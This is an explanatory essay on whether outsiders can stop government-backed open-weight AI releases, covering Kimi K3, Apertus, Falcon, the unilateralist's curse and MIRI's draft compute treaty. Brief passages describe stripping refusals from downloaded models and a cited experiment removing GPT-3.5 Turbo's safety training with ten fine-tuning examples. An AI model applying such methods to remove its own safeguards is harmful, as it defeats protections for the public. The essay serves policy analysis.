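# Can anyone stop open-weight AI models from spreading once a government wants them released?

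## What government-backed release means, and where it could be stopped

An open-weight model is an AI system whose developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download, run and alter such a model. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable ones are Chinese, and cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

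A government that fears what strangers might do with such a model may want to stop its release, but it usually has no legal authority over the developer. The government that does have authority may have paid for the model, may be urging its companies to publish, or may not object. People disagree about whether outsiders (other governments, alliances, international bodies, foreign companies) can stop the spread in those circumstances. Some think nobody can stop a determined government, some think outsiders still have the means, and some think the outcome will depend on the releasing government's own interests. The answer depends largely on what "stop" refers to, because a model passes through several hands between the training run and the user.

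### Weights, release and access through a provider

Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, went through the whole process publicly in July 2026. Moonshot stores most of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at about four bits (half a byte) each, which would make roughly 1.4 terabytes. The download from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026) and fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

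On 16 July Moonshot opened K3 to the public without publishing any of those numbers. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), offered the model through the company's website, its apps and an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model. The price was $3 per million tokens, or word fragments, of new input and $15 per million tokens of output. The post promised the weights by 27 July. For those eleven days, anyone could use K3, but the public could not download its weights. Customers sent text to computers that Moonshot controlled and got text back. Moonshot could log or refuse a request, close an account, change the model overnight or switch it off, and the Chinese government could order the company to do any of these things.

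K3 launched on 16 July, but its release came on 27 July, when the weights went up as promised. From then on, as the blog Interconnected pointed out, anyone with enough computing power could run the model without dealing with its maker.

Published weights cannot be recalled, because anyone who downloads them has their own copy and nobody keeps a register of who holds one. Copies work offline, so cutting a connection cannot disable them. Holders can also train a copy further, for example to strip out its refusals, and pass the result on under another name. If Moonshot deleted its own page, existing copies would still work. Thirty-two companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledged in a joint statement of 24 July that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Xinhua's *Tech companies,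 organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that they were lobbying for open weights at the time, which makes the admission more credible than it would be from an opponent.

Moonshot AI still has a licence on K3, which allows anyone to copy, modify, distribute and sell the model free of charge, with two main exceptions. A business that rents out access to language models, and whose revenue with its affiliates exceeds $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement before it uses K3 commercially. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both. The nearest thing to a safety condition is a requirement that users comply with applicable law, and no clause lets Moonshot recall copies. These are commercial terms, and they bind companies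 that have something to lose in court. A criminal group or foreign intelligence service running K3 internally would not even breach the $20 million rule, because that use is exempt.

Developers of "open" models disclose different amounts. Moonshot AI released a technical report and software from its training system along with the weights, as it announced in *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"). Some developers also publish the training data and the full training method, which gives a competent reader much of what they need to build the next model as well as run this one.

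### Three ways a government can stand behind a release

The plainest form of backing is money. Switzerland paid for Apertus, a language model that two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Swisscom (2025), the telecoms company that supported the project, announced the first version on 2 September 2025. EPFL's *Apertus* describes two sizes of the model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. CSCS contributed more than 10 million hours of chip time on its Alps supercomputer, and the ETH Board, which supervises the federal universities and institutes, provided further funds. USI's *Apertus* (2025), from the university in Lugano, states that the Swiss Confederation funded the model. The team published everything, including the training data. In July 2026 it released Apertus 1.5 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits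 commercial use.

The United Arab Emirates has done the same on a larger budget. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models, belongs to the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council, as the European Open Source AI Index records. That council pledged $300 million in 2024 to a foundation for open-source work on Falcon, according to TII's *The UAE’s big bet on openness is paying off*. A second Emirati line comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. On 3 September 2026 MBZUAI (2026) released K2 Horizon, six models of up to 375 billion parameters with weights, code and training data, and presented them as the work of "national institutions". (The K2 name has nothing to do with Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.)

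The United States has preferred to encourage open release. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, of 23 July 2025, includes a passage headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", reproduced in a policy database as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The passage gives an economic reason, that startups and agencies can use open models without depending on a supplier or sending it sensitive data, and a strategic one, that open models could become global standards in parts of business and research and therefore have "geostrategic value". The plan leaves the decision to publish with the developer and commits the government to creating "a supportive environment for open models". The measures are modest: a better market for renting large amounts of computing power, wider access to private computing and models for researchers, and meetings to promote open models among small and medium-sized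 businesses. The passage neither orders anyone to publish nor funds a particular model.

The US government still favored open models a year later. In August 2026 the White House showed companies a framework for testing advanced models before launch, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would be exempt. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes US open-weight models"), only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would go to the government for voluntary testing, though an open-weight model might face review later if its abilities jumped. But the government's support had limits. The White House's list of 15 critical technologies that same month omitted open-weight AI, as Stan (2026) observed in *The US critical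 tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. By December a software trade group was urging lawmakers to preserve access to such models, according to Dille (2026) in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

A government can also simply let a release happen, as happened with K3. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted the model on 18 July, nine days before the weights appeared, and said the full weights would follow soon. Officials therefore knew what was coming, and Moonshot published the weights on the date it had set. A notice on a city website is decent evidence that nobody in authority minded the release, but only weak evidence that China's leadership wanted it.

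An outsider trying to stop a release would have to change something different in each case. For Apertus or Falcon, it would be a public budget set by the same state that owns or supervises the developer. American encouragement does not depend on a single decision that a foreign government could get reversed, and if one developer were persuaded not to publish, the others still could. The company behind K3 acted for its own reasons and might act differently if its customers, investors or government gave it cause to.

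It also matters that the firmest backing has not gone to the most capable models. One of the leaders of Apertus told CSCS (2026) that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". K3, which its government merely allowed, was by Moonshot AI's own account behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models it was tested against. So the releases that would worry an outsider most are, so far, ones where the releasing government has shown the least commitment. (Nor has anyone tested the commitment of the others. No country has threatened Switzerland with sanctions over Apertus.)

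### Four places to intervene

Someone could step in at any of four stages between the idea of a model and its use by a stranger. The people with authority and what counts as success change from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Who has authority | What "prevented" means there |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The releasing government, over the developer; governments of chip-making countries, over what their companies export | The model never exists, or arrives later or weaker |
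| Publication | The developer and the releasing government | The model exists, but its weights stay on the developer's computers |
| Distribution | The hosting sites and the governments they answer to | Copies exist, but fewer people obtain them, or obtain them later |
| Use | Each government in its own territory; cloud companies, over their customers | Copies are plentiful, but some people cannot run them or may not |

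A policy can succeed in one row and fail in the next. A country that forbids its own companies to run K3 keeps the model out of those companies but does not affect copies abroad. A developer that keeps its weights private may still sell the model's services worldwide, which spreads the capability without a release, though the provider can revoke access.

Outsiders can affect whether there is anything to release only during training, when they may control an excludable input, meaning something the developer needs and they can withhold. For a large model, the obvious candidate is computing power. In its release-day statement for K3, Moonshot AI described its own supply as less than ample and credited new techniques with raising the intelligence it got from each unit of computing by a factor of 2.5 over the previous generation. Scarcity evidently constrained K3 but did not stop it, and the company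 responded by finding ways to need less computing power.

Publication is the step in the sequence that involves the fewest decisions, because one company chooses whether and when to release the model. K3's release date was public. Hours before the release, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page on Hugging Face showed a countdown, and 1,821 people had signed up to be notified. Outsiders had eleven days' warning and could have offered incentives to Moonshot or the Chinese government, or threatened them, but only the Chinese government could have ordered the company not to publish.

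At least one outside team almost certainly had Kimi K3's weights before the public did. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published on release day by the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models, describes how the firm Inferact had already trained a small companion model that speeds K3 up by working from its internal states. That sort of work requires the weights themselves. A government that wanted to stop publication at the last minute would also have had to consider those copies.

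The decision to release weights comes up again with every new model. Moonshot released the weights of a successor in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Intervention at this stage can only affect models that have not yet been released.

A foreign government may have more authority over distribution than it expected. Moonshot published K3 on Hugging Face, an American company, so Washington could in principle order it to take the page down. But the model's information page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, also links to ModelScope, a similar Chinese site. On release day, Willison found seven providers already selling access to K3. An order to Hugging Face would have inconvenienced people who had not yet downloaded the files, but the licence permits anyone who already has them to pass them on.

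Hardware is a real bottleneck to using K3. The model consists of 896 specialist sub-networks, called experts, of which 16 are active for each token. Different tokens use different experts, so the machine has to hold all of them in fast memory. According to vLLM, the easiest way to do that is with eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips, while the slightly older Nvidia B200 requires at least sixteen. vLLM's deployment guide, *Kimi K3*, advises using several machines for production traffic, and Moonshot AI itself recommended 64 or more chips for efficient service.

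Those figures put buying the equipment out of a hobbyist's reach, but it can be rented. The day after release, the cloud company Hyperstack (2026) ran K3 on 32 Nvidia H100s, older chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, at $64 an hour. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. This was a vendor's single demonstration of its own product. A full day at that rate costs about $1,500, which a small company or a moderately funded criminal group could afford. Most people who use K3 will buy access from a provider instead of running it themselves.

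Very large models are therefore used mostly through data centres. Governments can identify the owners of those data centres and require them to check who their customers are, or forbid them to host a particular model. Governments have less control over the use of small models, and many open-weight models are small. MBZUAI designed the smallest K2 Horizon model, at 0.9 billion parameters, to run on a watch, and the 7-billion version to run on a phone. These models can do far less than K3, but people can run them without a cloud company, so a government that wanted to control their use would have to search private devices for the files.

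## The view that a determined government cannot be stopped

Some people think outsiders are almost as helpless at the earlier stages as they are against small models on private devices, provided the government with authority over the developer wants the release to happen. They usually give only part of the case. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng: "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." The whole argument has four premises:

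1. The releasing government has authority over the developer, and outsiders do not.
2. One publication supplies everyone who wants the model.
3. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and nobody can undo it.
4. Pressure short of war, such as sanctions, denied supplies and threats, has failed against determined states.

So if a determined government wants an open-weight model released, outsiders cannot stop it from spreading.

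Premises 2 and 3 are about computer files in general and would be just as true of encryption software. Premises 1 and 4 are about politics, and the usual evidence for premise 4 is that Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions and export controls. The political premises are meant to show that outsiders cannot prevent publication, and the technical ones that they cannot contain the model afterwards. The argument requires both claims, so a critic needs to refute only one of them.

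The argument also has a gap, because none of its four premises covers training. It needs a further claim, that outsiders can't prevent a government from training a model by withholding resources. Two scholars who dislike comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons have argued for this claim.

### Horowitz and Kahn: nothing to withhold

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model for governing AI. Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, replied in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI and nuclear technology differ too much for that to work.

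Horowitz and Kahn mainly argue that AI has no excludable input, meaning one that others can't get without the countries that control it. They describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials" whose members supply countries that want nuclear energy and refuse those that want bombs. Such a cartel works only if its members control an excludable input, as they do with plutonium and enriched uranium.

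Computing power comes closest to being a point of control. Nvidia dominates the design of advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn give several reasons why this control is weaker than it looks. Smugglers have reportedly taken advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale. The current suppliers' lead is temporary, because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up, and expertise in making slightly older chips is already spreading and is still very useful. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given result. (Moonshot's savings on K3 are a later example.) A trained model is also software, and companies usually make money by getting software to as many people as possible.

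They also argue that AI's strategic value rises gradually with its performance, as with engines or electricity, whereas even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. This matters for control because a slightly worse model can be a good substitute. If open-weight models that trail the leaders are good enough for most business, criminal and core military purposes, states have less reason to stockpile restricted chips, and watching a few leading companies no longer limits the uses that matter.

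AI also has a wider range of uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and arguments about it are hard to separate from arguments about weapons. AI has ordinary uses in nearly every industry, so far more people have an honest reason to want it, and a control aimed at the dangerous uses also hinders all the others.

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls give a country "a window of time" before competitors catch up, and that the country must then decide how to use it. They favor working on shared technical standards instead, like those the International Civil Aviation Organization sets for aircraft.

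Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear framework but reach a similar conclusion to people who argue from nuclear history. Those people note that controls failed to stop some states from building bombs, even though bombs require rare materials. Horowitz and Kahn note that AI does not require rare materials. AI therefore seems harder to contain than nuclear weapons.

But the combination is weaker than it looks, because the point about gradual value counts against premise 4. A state may put up with decades of sanctions to get a nuclear bomb because having one makes an enormous difference. It has much less reason to do so for a model somewhat better than those already available. Horowitz and Kahn are also writing about states that want to have AI, and a government could badly want a powerful model without wanting to give it away.

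### One willing government is enough

Suppose outsiders do talk one government out of a release. Another government may have authority over a developer with a comparable model, and it may say yes. The chance that at least one government allows a release is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the chance that government *i* allows it in a given year, and ∏ is an instruction to multiply the terms for all the governments together. Each (1 − pᵢ) is the chance that one government holds back. Their product is the chance that they all do, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that somebody does not.

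If five governments can supply the model, and each has an independent 20% chance of allowing its release this year, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least one allows it is therefore about 67%, even though each government on its own will probably refuse.

The 20% is invented. For models at today's level, China's real figure has been close to 100%, so the calculation is more useful for future models that would make governments hesitate. The answer also depends heavily on how many governments are able and on whether they decide separately:

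| Governments able to supply the model, each with a 20% chance | Release within one year | Release within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Five, deciding separately | 67% | over 99% |
| Five, following a common decision in half of all years | 44% | 94% |
| Five, always following a common decision | 20% | 67% |
| Two, deciding separately | 36% | 89% |
| One | 20% | 67% |

The right-hand column is based on the assumption that governments decide afresh each year. Real governments are more consistent, so the column probably overstates the risk from one that has already refused several times.

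Few governments can currently supply the most capable models, and two is a more realistic count than five. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and American companies make the strongest closed ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance in the United States and about 15% in China. But the number of governments that can supply models at any given level of ability grows over time, because training a model to that level gets cheaper. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates can already supply models that would have been impressive a few years ago.

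Governments' choices may also move together. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026) reported signs that Washington and Beijing both meant to rein in open-weight models, Washington by blacklisting some Chinese technology companies and Beijing through export restrictions. Such signals do not bind governments, and within weeks the White House was planning to exempt open models from its testing scheme. A shared shock could have a stronger effect. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes a possible future in which criminals use open-weight models for hacking, the damage runs to billions of dollars, and "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". If that happened, all governments would at once become less likely to allow the next release.

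But when one country holds back, it leaves customers for its rivals, who then have more to gain from releasing. If that makes them more likely to release, the combined chance can be higher than 67%.

The chances need not be equal either. If four governments each have a 5% chance of allowing release and a fifth has a 70% chance, the chance that at least one does is 76%, nearly all of it due to the fifth. Outsiders would then do better to focus on the most willing government than to collect promises from the reluctant ones.

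### The unilateralist's curse

The governments in this calculation need not be reckless or selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, get the same formula from agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each agent estimates the value of an action, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The unilateralist's curse is that a harmful action goes ahead if the most optimistic agent overestimates its value by enough, which becomes more likely as the number of agents grows.

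Suppose a release would do net harm equal to one standard deviation of the agents' errors. A single agent would wrongly judge it beneficial about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. If the harm were two standard deviations, the chance with five agents would be only 11%. The curse is therefore worst for moderately harmful releases, which a sensible government could easily judge beneficial, and weaker for models whose dangers are obvious.

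The model fits governments imperfectly because it treats their errors as independent. Officials in different countries often read the same test results and experts, which lowers the chance that exactly one government errs. The model also leaves out self-interest, which can lead a government to allow a release that it knows is bad for everyone else.

One of the paper's historical cases shows how publishing a bomb design differs from publishing an AI model. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept the secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. Readers still lacked the plutonium to build a bomb, whereas someone who downloads an AI model gets the finished product and needs only the hardware to run it.

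Bostrom and colleagues think agents in this position should be more reluctant to act alone. In their worked example, one of two agents should act only if it estimates the value of acting at more than 0.54 units, and one of four only if the estimate is above 1. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also suggest deferring to laws or institutions that settle who decides. That is easy enough to arrange within a country, but no international institution has that authority over model weights.

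Attempts at joint restraint have the same problem, because one agent can also block something that needs everyone's agreement. The paper's example is the United Nations Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each have a veto. The two governments with authority over the most capable developers both have a veto, so either could block binding UN sanctions over its own release.

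The formula gives the chance that somebody releases a model but doesn't measure whether the release is harmful, so none of this proves that acting alone is usually a mistake. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay written in reply, argues that acting alone is usually good. People who favor open weights could accept every number above and welcome the result.

### The displacement argument

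Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models may even make things worse. If governments cut off access without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to use AI through informal channels that nobody monitors, poorer countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand to move to suppliers outside Western regulation. Almost nobody would then be able to audit AI use that could otherwise have been at least partly audited.

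He adds that restriction misses part of the problem, because people can strip the safety training out of closed models too. He cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues stripped it out of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training the model further on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20.

The evidence that use moves is indirect. In one criminal case, a network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, until American authorities shut it down. The case shows that people evade controls on valuable hardware, but not how many chips got through compared with how many would have been shipped without controls. It also concerns chips, which are much harder to copy than weights.

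Gomes also points out that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free programs now let people run compressed models at home. This growth happened while open-weight models were legal almost everywhere, so it shows how hard a ban would be to enforce but not how people would react to one.

His third item is a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This comes closest to showing displacement, since it involves people using tools despite a ban. But an employer's rule is much weaker than a law, the tools were public services available to anyone with a browser, and the 69% includes organizations that only suspected such use.

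Gomes is more careful than his title suggests. He accepts that limiting access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that this benefit may be lost where no supervised alternative exists.

There is better evidence that users would have somewhere to go. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting involved in dangerous biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Had Washington blocked gpt-oss, anyone who wanted that ability could have downloaded a Chinese model with much the same. (OpenAI's researchers still concluded that their release could add something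 new.)

People also seem willing to use the Chinese models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that they made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. It predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would redirect the spread of open AI toward China. The technology companies that signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a joint statement published by Microsoft in July 2026, also warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". They have money at stake, and the statement gives no figures for the effect.

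If the United States restricts its models while China does not, users can switch to Chinese models. But if both restrict their models, users have no equal substitute until someone else catches up. Displacement is therefore a good argument against restriction by a single country, but it does not settle what several countries could do together.

### The best reply to each premise

Outsiders have no authority over the developer, but they can bargain with the government that does. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), read this as Beijing making clear that it can shut off the flow of open models, even though it isn't doing so now. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has yet to decide how to balance openness against control,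 and notes that Xi Jinping called for both in the same speech in July. If Beijing can stop releases but hasn't decided whether to, others can try to influence it. MacCarthy suggests offering access to the American market, where any AI model, foreign or domestic, would have to meet American safety rules before its maker could sell it. Bargaining won't work on a government that has decided on release and does not care what it would lose, but nobody has shown that China's is such a government.

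*One publication supplies everyone.* Publication gives everyone the file, but not the ability to use it on a large scale. *We have no plan for preventing loss of control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that open weights give weaker groups access to a model but don't give them more computing power. Running thousands of copies of K3 in a hacking campaign would take a data centre. But the same post notes that getting instructions for a dangerous weapon and some help with laboratory mistakes takes very little computing. A shortage of computing power therefore limits misuse on a large scale, but not misuse that needs only a few good answers.

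*Nobody can undo the copying.* Almost everyone accepts this, including Anthropic, which sells closed models, and the companies that lobbied for open ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and calls it irresponsible to release a model that can create weapons of mass destruction. The counterargument is that a government can make copies harder to get without destroying them all. MacCarthy compares dangerous models to guns and child abuse images, which governments ban without expecting to eliminate them. American law applies to many of the hosting sites and cloud companies that most people depend on, so a ban would push the models underground, where ordinary users would not bother to look.

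MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary users, but they are not the main worry. A competent criminal group or a foreign intelligence service would bother, and he says that the real difficulty lies offshore, beyond American law. *Geopolitical Considerations*, published by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration in 2024, says that a country that prohibits open weights while others allow them has to block the foreign websites that host them.

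*Pressure short of war has failed against determined states.* This premise is the easiest to get wrong because it is nearly true by definition. If "determined" describes the states that kept going despite sanctions, sanctions always fail against determined states, and the premise doesn't help identify those states beforehand. Anyone using it to predict what will happen with AI needs separate evidence that the releasing government would accept serious losses to publish a model. Pakistan and North Korea accepted such losses to get a weapon that they then controlled, whereas a government that backs an open-weight release would be giving the model away to its rivals as well as its friends.

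## The view that outsiders can still prevent release

A government loses less by giving up an open-weight release than by giving up a nuclear weapons programme, because it still has the model. Its ministries and armed forces can use the model, and the company that made it can sell access. The government loses only what publication would have added, such as customers, prestige or goodwill abroad. Penalties too weak to stop North Korea from building a bomb might therefore be enough to stop a government from publishing a model.

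Suppose publishing is worth *G* more to a government than keeping the model private, and outsiders threaten a penalty that would cost it *L*. If the government thinks there is a chance *q* that they will follow through, the threat works when

*q* × *L* > *G*

A ruler who thinks a bomb will keep him in power values it so highly that no penalty short of war exceeds his gain, *G*. For a model release, *G* may be an amount of money that outsiders could match. If there is a 50% chance that outsiders will impose the penalty, it has to be worth more than twice *G* to deter the release.

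The argument's weak point is *q*. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, and a government that would accept heavy losses to stop a hostile country from getting a bomb might accept very small ones to stop a model slightly better than those people can already download. The argument is therefore strongest for a model that frightens outsiders but benefits its own government only modestly. There is little evidence yet about how determined either side would be.

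The case also rests on how hard it is to train a leading model unnoticed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They cite David Luan, head of an Amazon research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget.

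The buildings are conspicuous too. One Nvidia H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can see the substations and transmission lines such a site needs, and the heat it gives off. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 such chips.

But these facts are about training. One person with an internet connection can publish a finished model, so most plans to prevent release try to prevent training.

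### A treaty that limits training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks) because they think it could cause human extinction. Their paper includes a full draft treaty in fifteen articles. The paper had at least one predecessor, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

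The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, which other powers could join later. The rules depend on how much computation a training run uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs:

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, shows its code and data, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
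| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴. The treaty would have banned both. Kimi K3 is far larger than either and almost certainly took more compute to train.

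To check compliance, each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities that it declares to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Inspectors would monitor the declared sites in person and through tamper-proof cameras, measure their power use, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and countries outside the treaty could not normally buy them. If one member suspected another of hiding a site, it could request a challenge inspection. If the Council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in.

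The draft contains very little about weights. It bans the publication of prohibited research, but no article stops a developer from publishing a model it was allowed to train. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't prevent people from using weights that are already public, and try only to limit how much anyone can improve those models. In a separate list of steps governments could take immediately, they suggest that the United States work with China on standards for open-weight models, covering risks such as biological weapons.

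*Superintelligence Strategy* addresses publication itself, suggesting an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. It compares the ban to the Biological Weapons Convention. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. The ban would leave most open-weight models alone, but it would require governments to agree on a test of expertise and run it before publication.

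The argument that one willing government is enough would not hold under a working treaty. In the earlier example, a release was far less likely when the five governments followed a common decision. A treaty that bans the training outright should make a release even less likely, because there would be no new model to release.

Enforcement is the main difficulty. Under the MIRI draft, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage or seize chips, or destroy them by military force, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. These measures could all apply to countries that never signed. A country that wanted to leave would first have to give twelve months' notice and surrender its large chip clusters.

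This might work against Switzerland or the United Arab Emirates, but it is much harder to imagine it working against the United States or China. Both have nuclear weapons, and either could veto a challenge inspection of its own sites, because the draft requires the whole Executive Council to agree to one. Each could still spy on the other, and the draft would let a member act alone on good evidence. But acting alone could mean bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country and trusting that its government, having just broken the treaty, would keep its promise not to retaliate.

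Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, conceding that penalties did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear treaty. They mention some stronger options that they left out of the draft. Each side could install switches in its own chips that let the other side shut them down permanently. New chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep running, or the most important hardware could be kept in third countries that would confiscate it if its owner withdrew from the treaty. These arrangements are attractive because they would not require an attack. But governments would have to accept them while they still supported the treaty, and a government that expected to change its mind would refuse.

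So the treaty would mostly restrain smaller countries while Washington and Beijing both wanted it to. That would still be very valuable. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a joint pause that nobody enforced in other countries would probably last a couple of years. They also say the political will for the treaty does not exist.

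### Verified limits on research

A limit on training also depends on finding the chips. Scher and colleagues calculated how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the banned level, assuming that the chips run at half their top speed in eight-bit arithmetic, and judged how hard each size would be to find:

| Hidden cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding it |
|---|---|---|
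| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

The row for 100 chips presents the most difficulty. A cluster of that size would have cost about $3 million in 2025, and in just under a year it could match the computation that went into DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of its time. That would do little harm at first, because anyone can already download DeepSeek-V3, but the danger would grow as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, the hidden cluster could do in 13 days what used to take it 117.

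The MIRI draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. In a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher (2026) lists 28 measures for checking compliance. Eight are for finding or discouraging secret projects, twelve for watching organizations that have declared themselves, five for checking what known chips are doing, and three for keeping models and methods from spreading.

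For secret projects, Scher has the most faith in whistleblowers and ordinary spying. A secret AI project needs skilled people, and some of them may be frightened of what they are building. He would pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

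He prefers automated checks for declared companies. An AI system could read a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it contains forbidden work, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mostly because investors and researchers would avoid illegal work. He calls the figure speculative.

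The obvious objection is that research is much easier to hide than a large training run. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. A treaty could give inspectors the right to search suspicious sites, but they would need to know where to look. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows inspections at short notice, but no member has ever asked for one.

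Scher has a partial answer. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need a big cluster to find out which of its ideas worked at scale. Inspectors would be watching the big clusters and could check any code run there for unfamiliar methods. The team could keep making discoveries, but it would struggle to use them at full scale without a large data centre that nobody else knew about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

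Open-weight models have another safeguard because anyone can examine them once they are published. One of Scher's 28 measures is to test new models for abilities that the permitted computing and methods can't explain. A country that secretly trained a banned model and then released it would therefore give inspectors evidence of the violation. Inspectors could not recall that model, but the risk of being caught might deter a government that had other things to lose, though not one that was breaking the rules openly.

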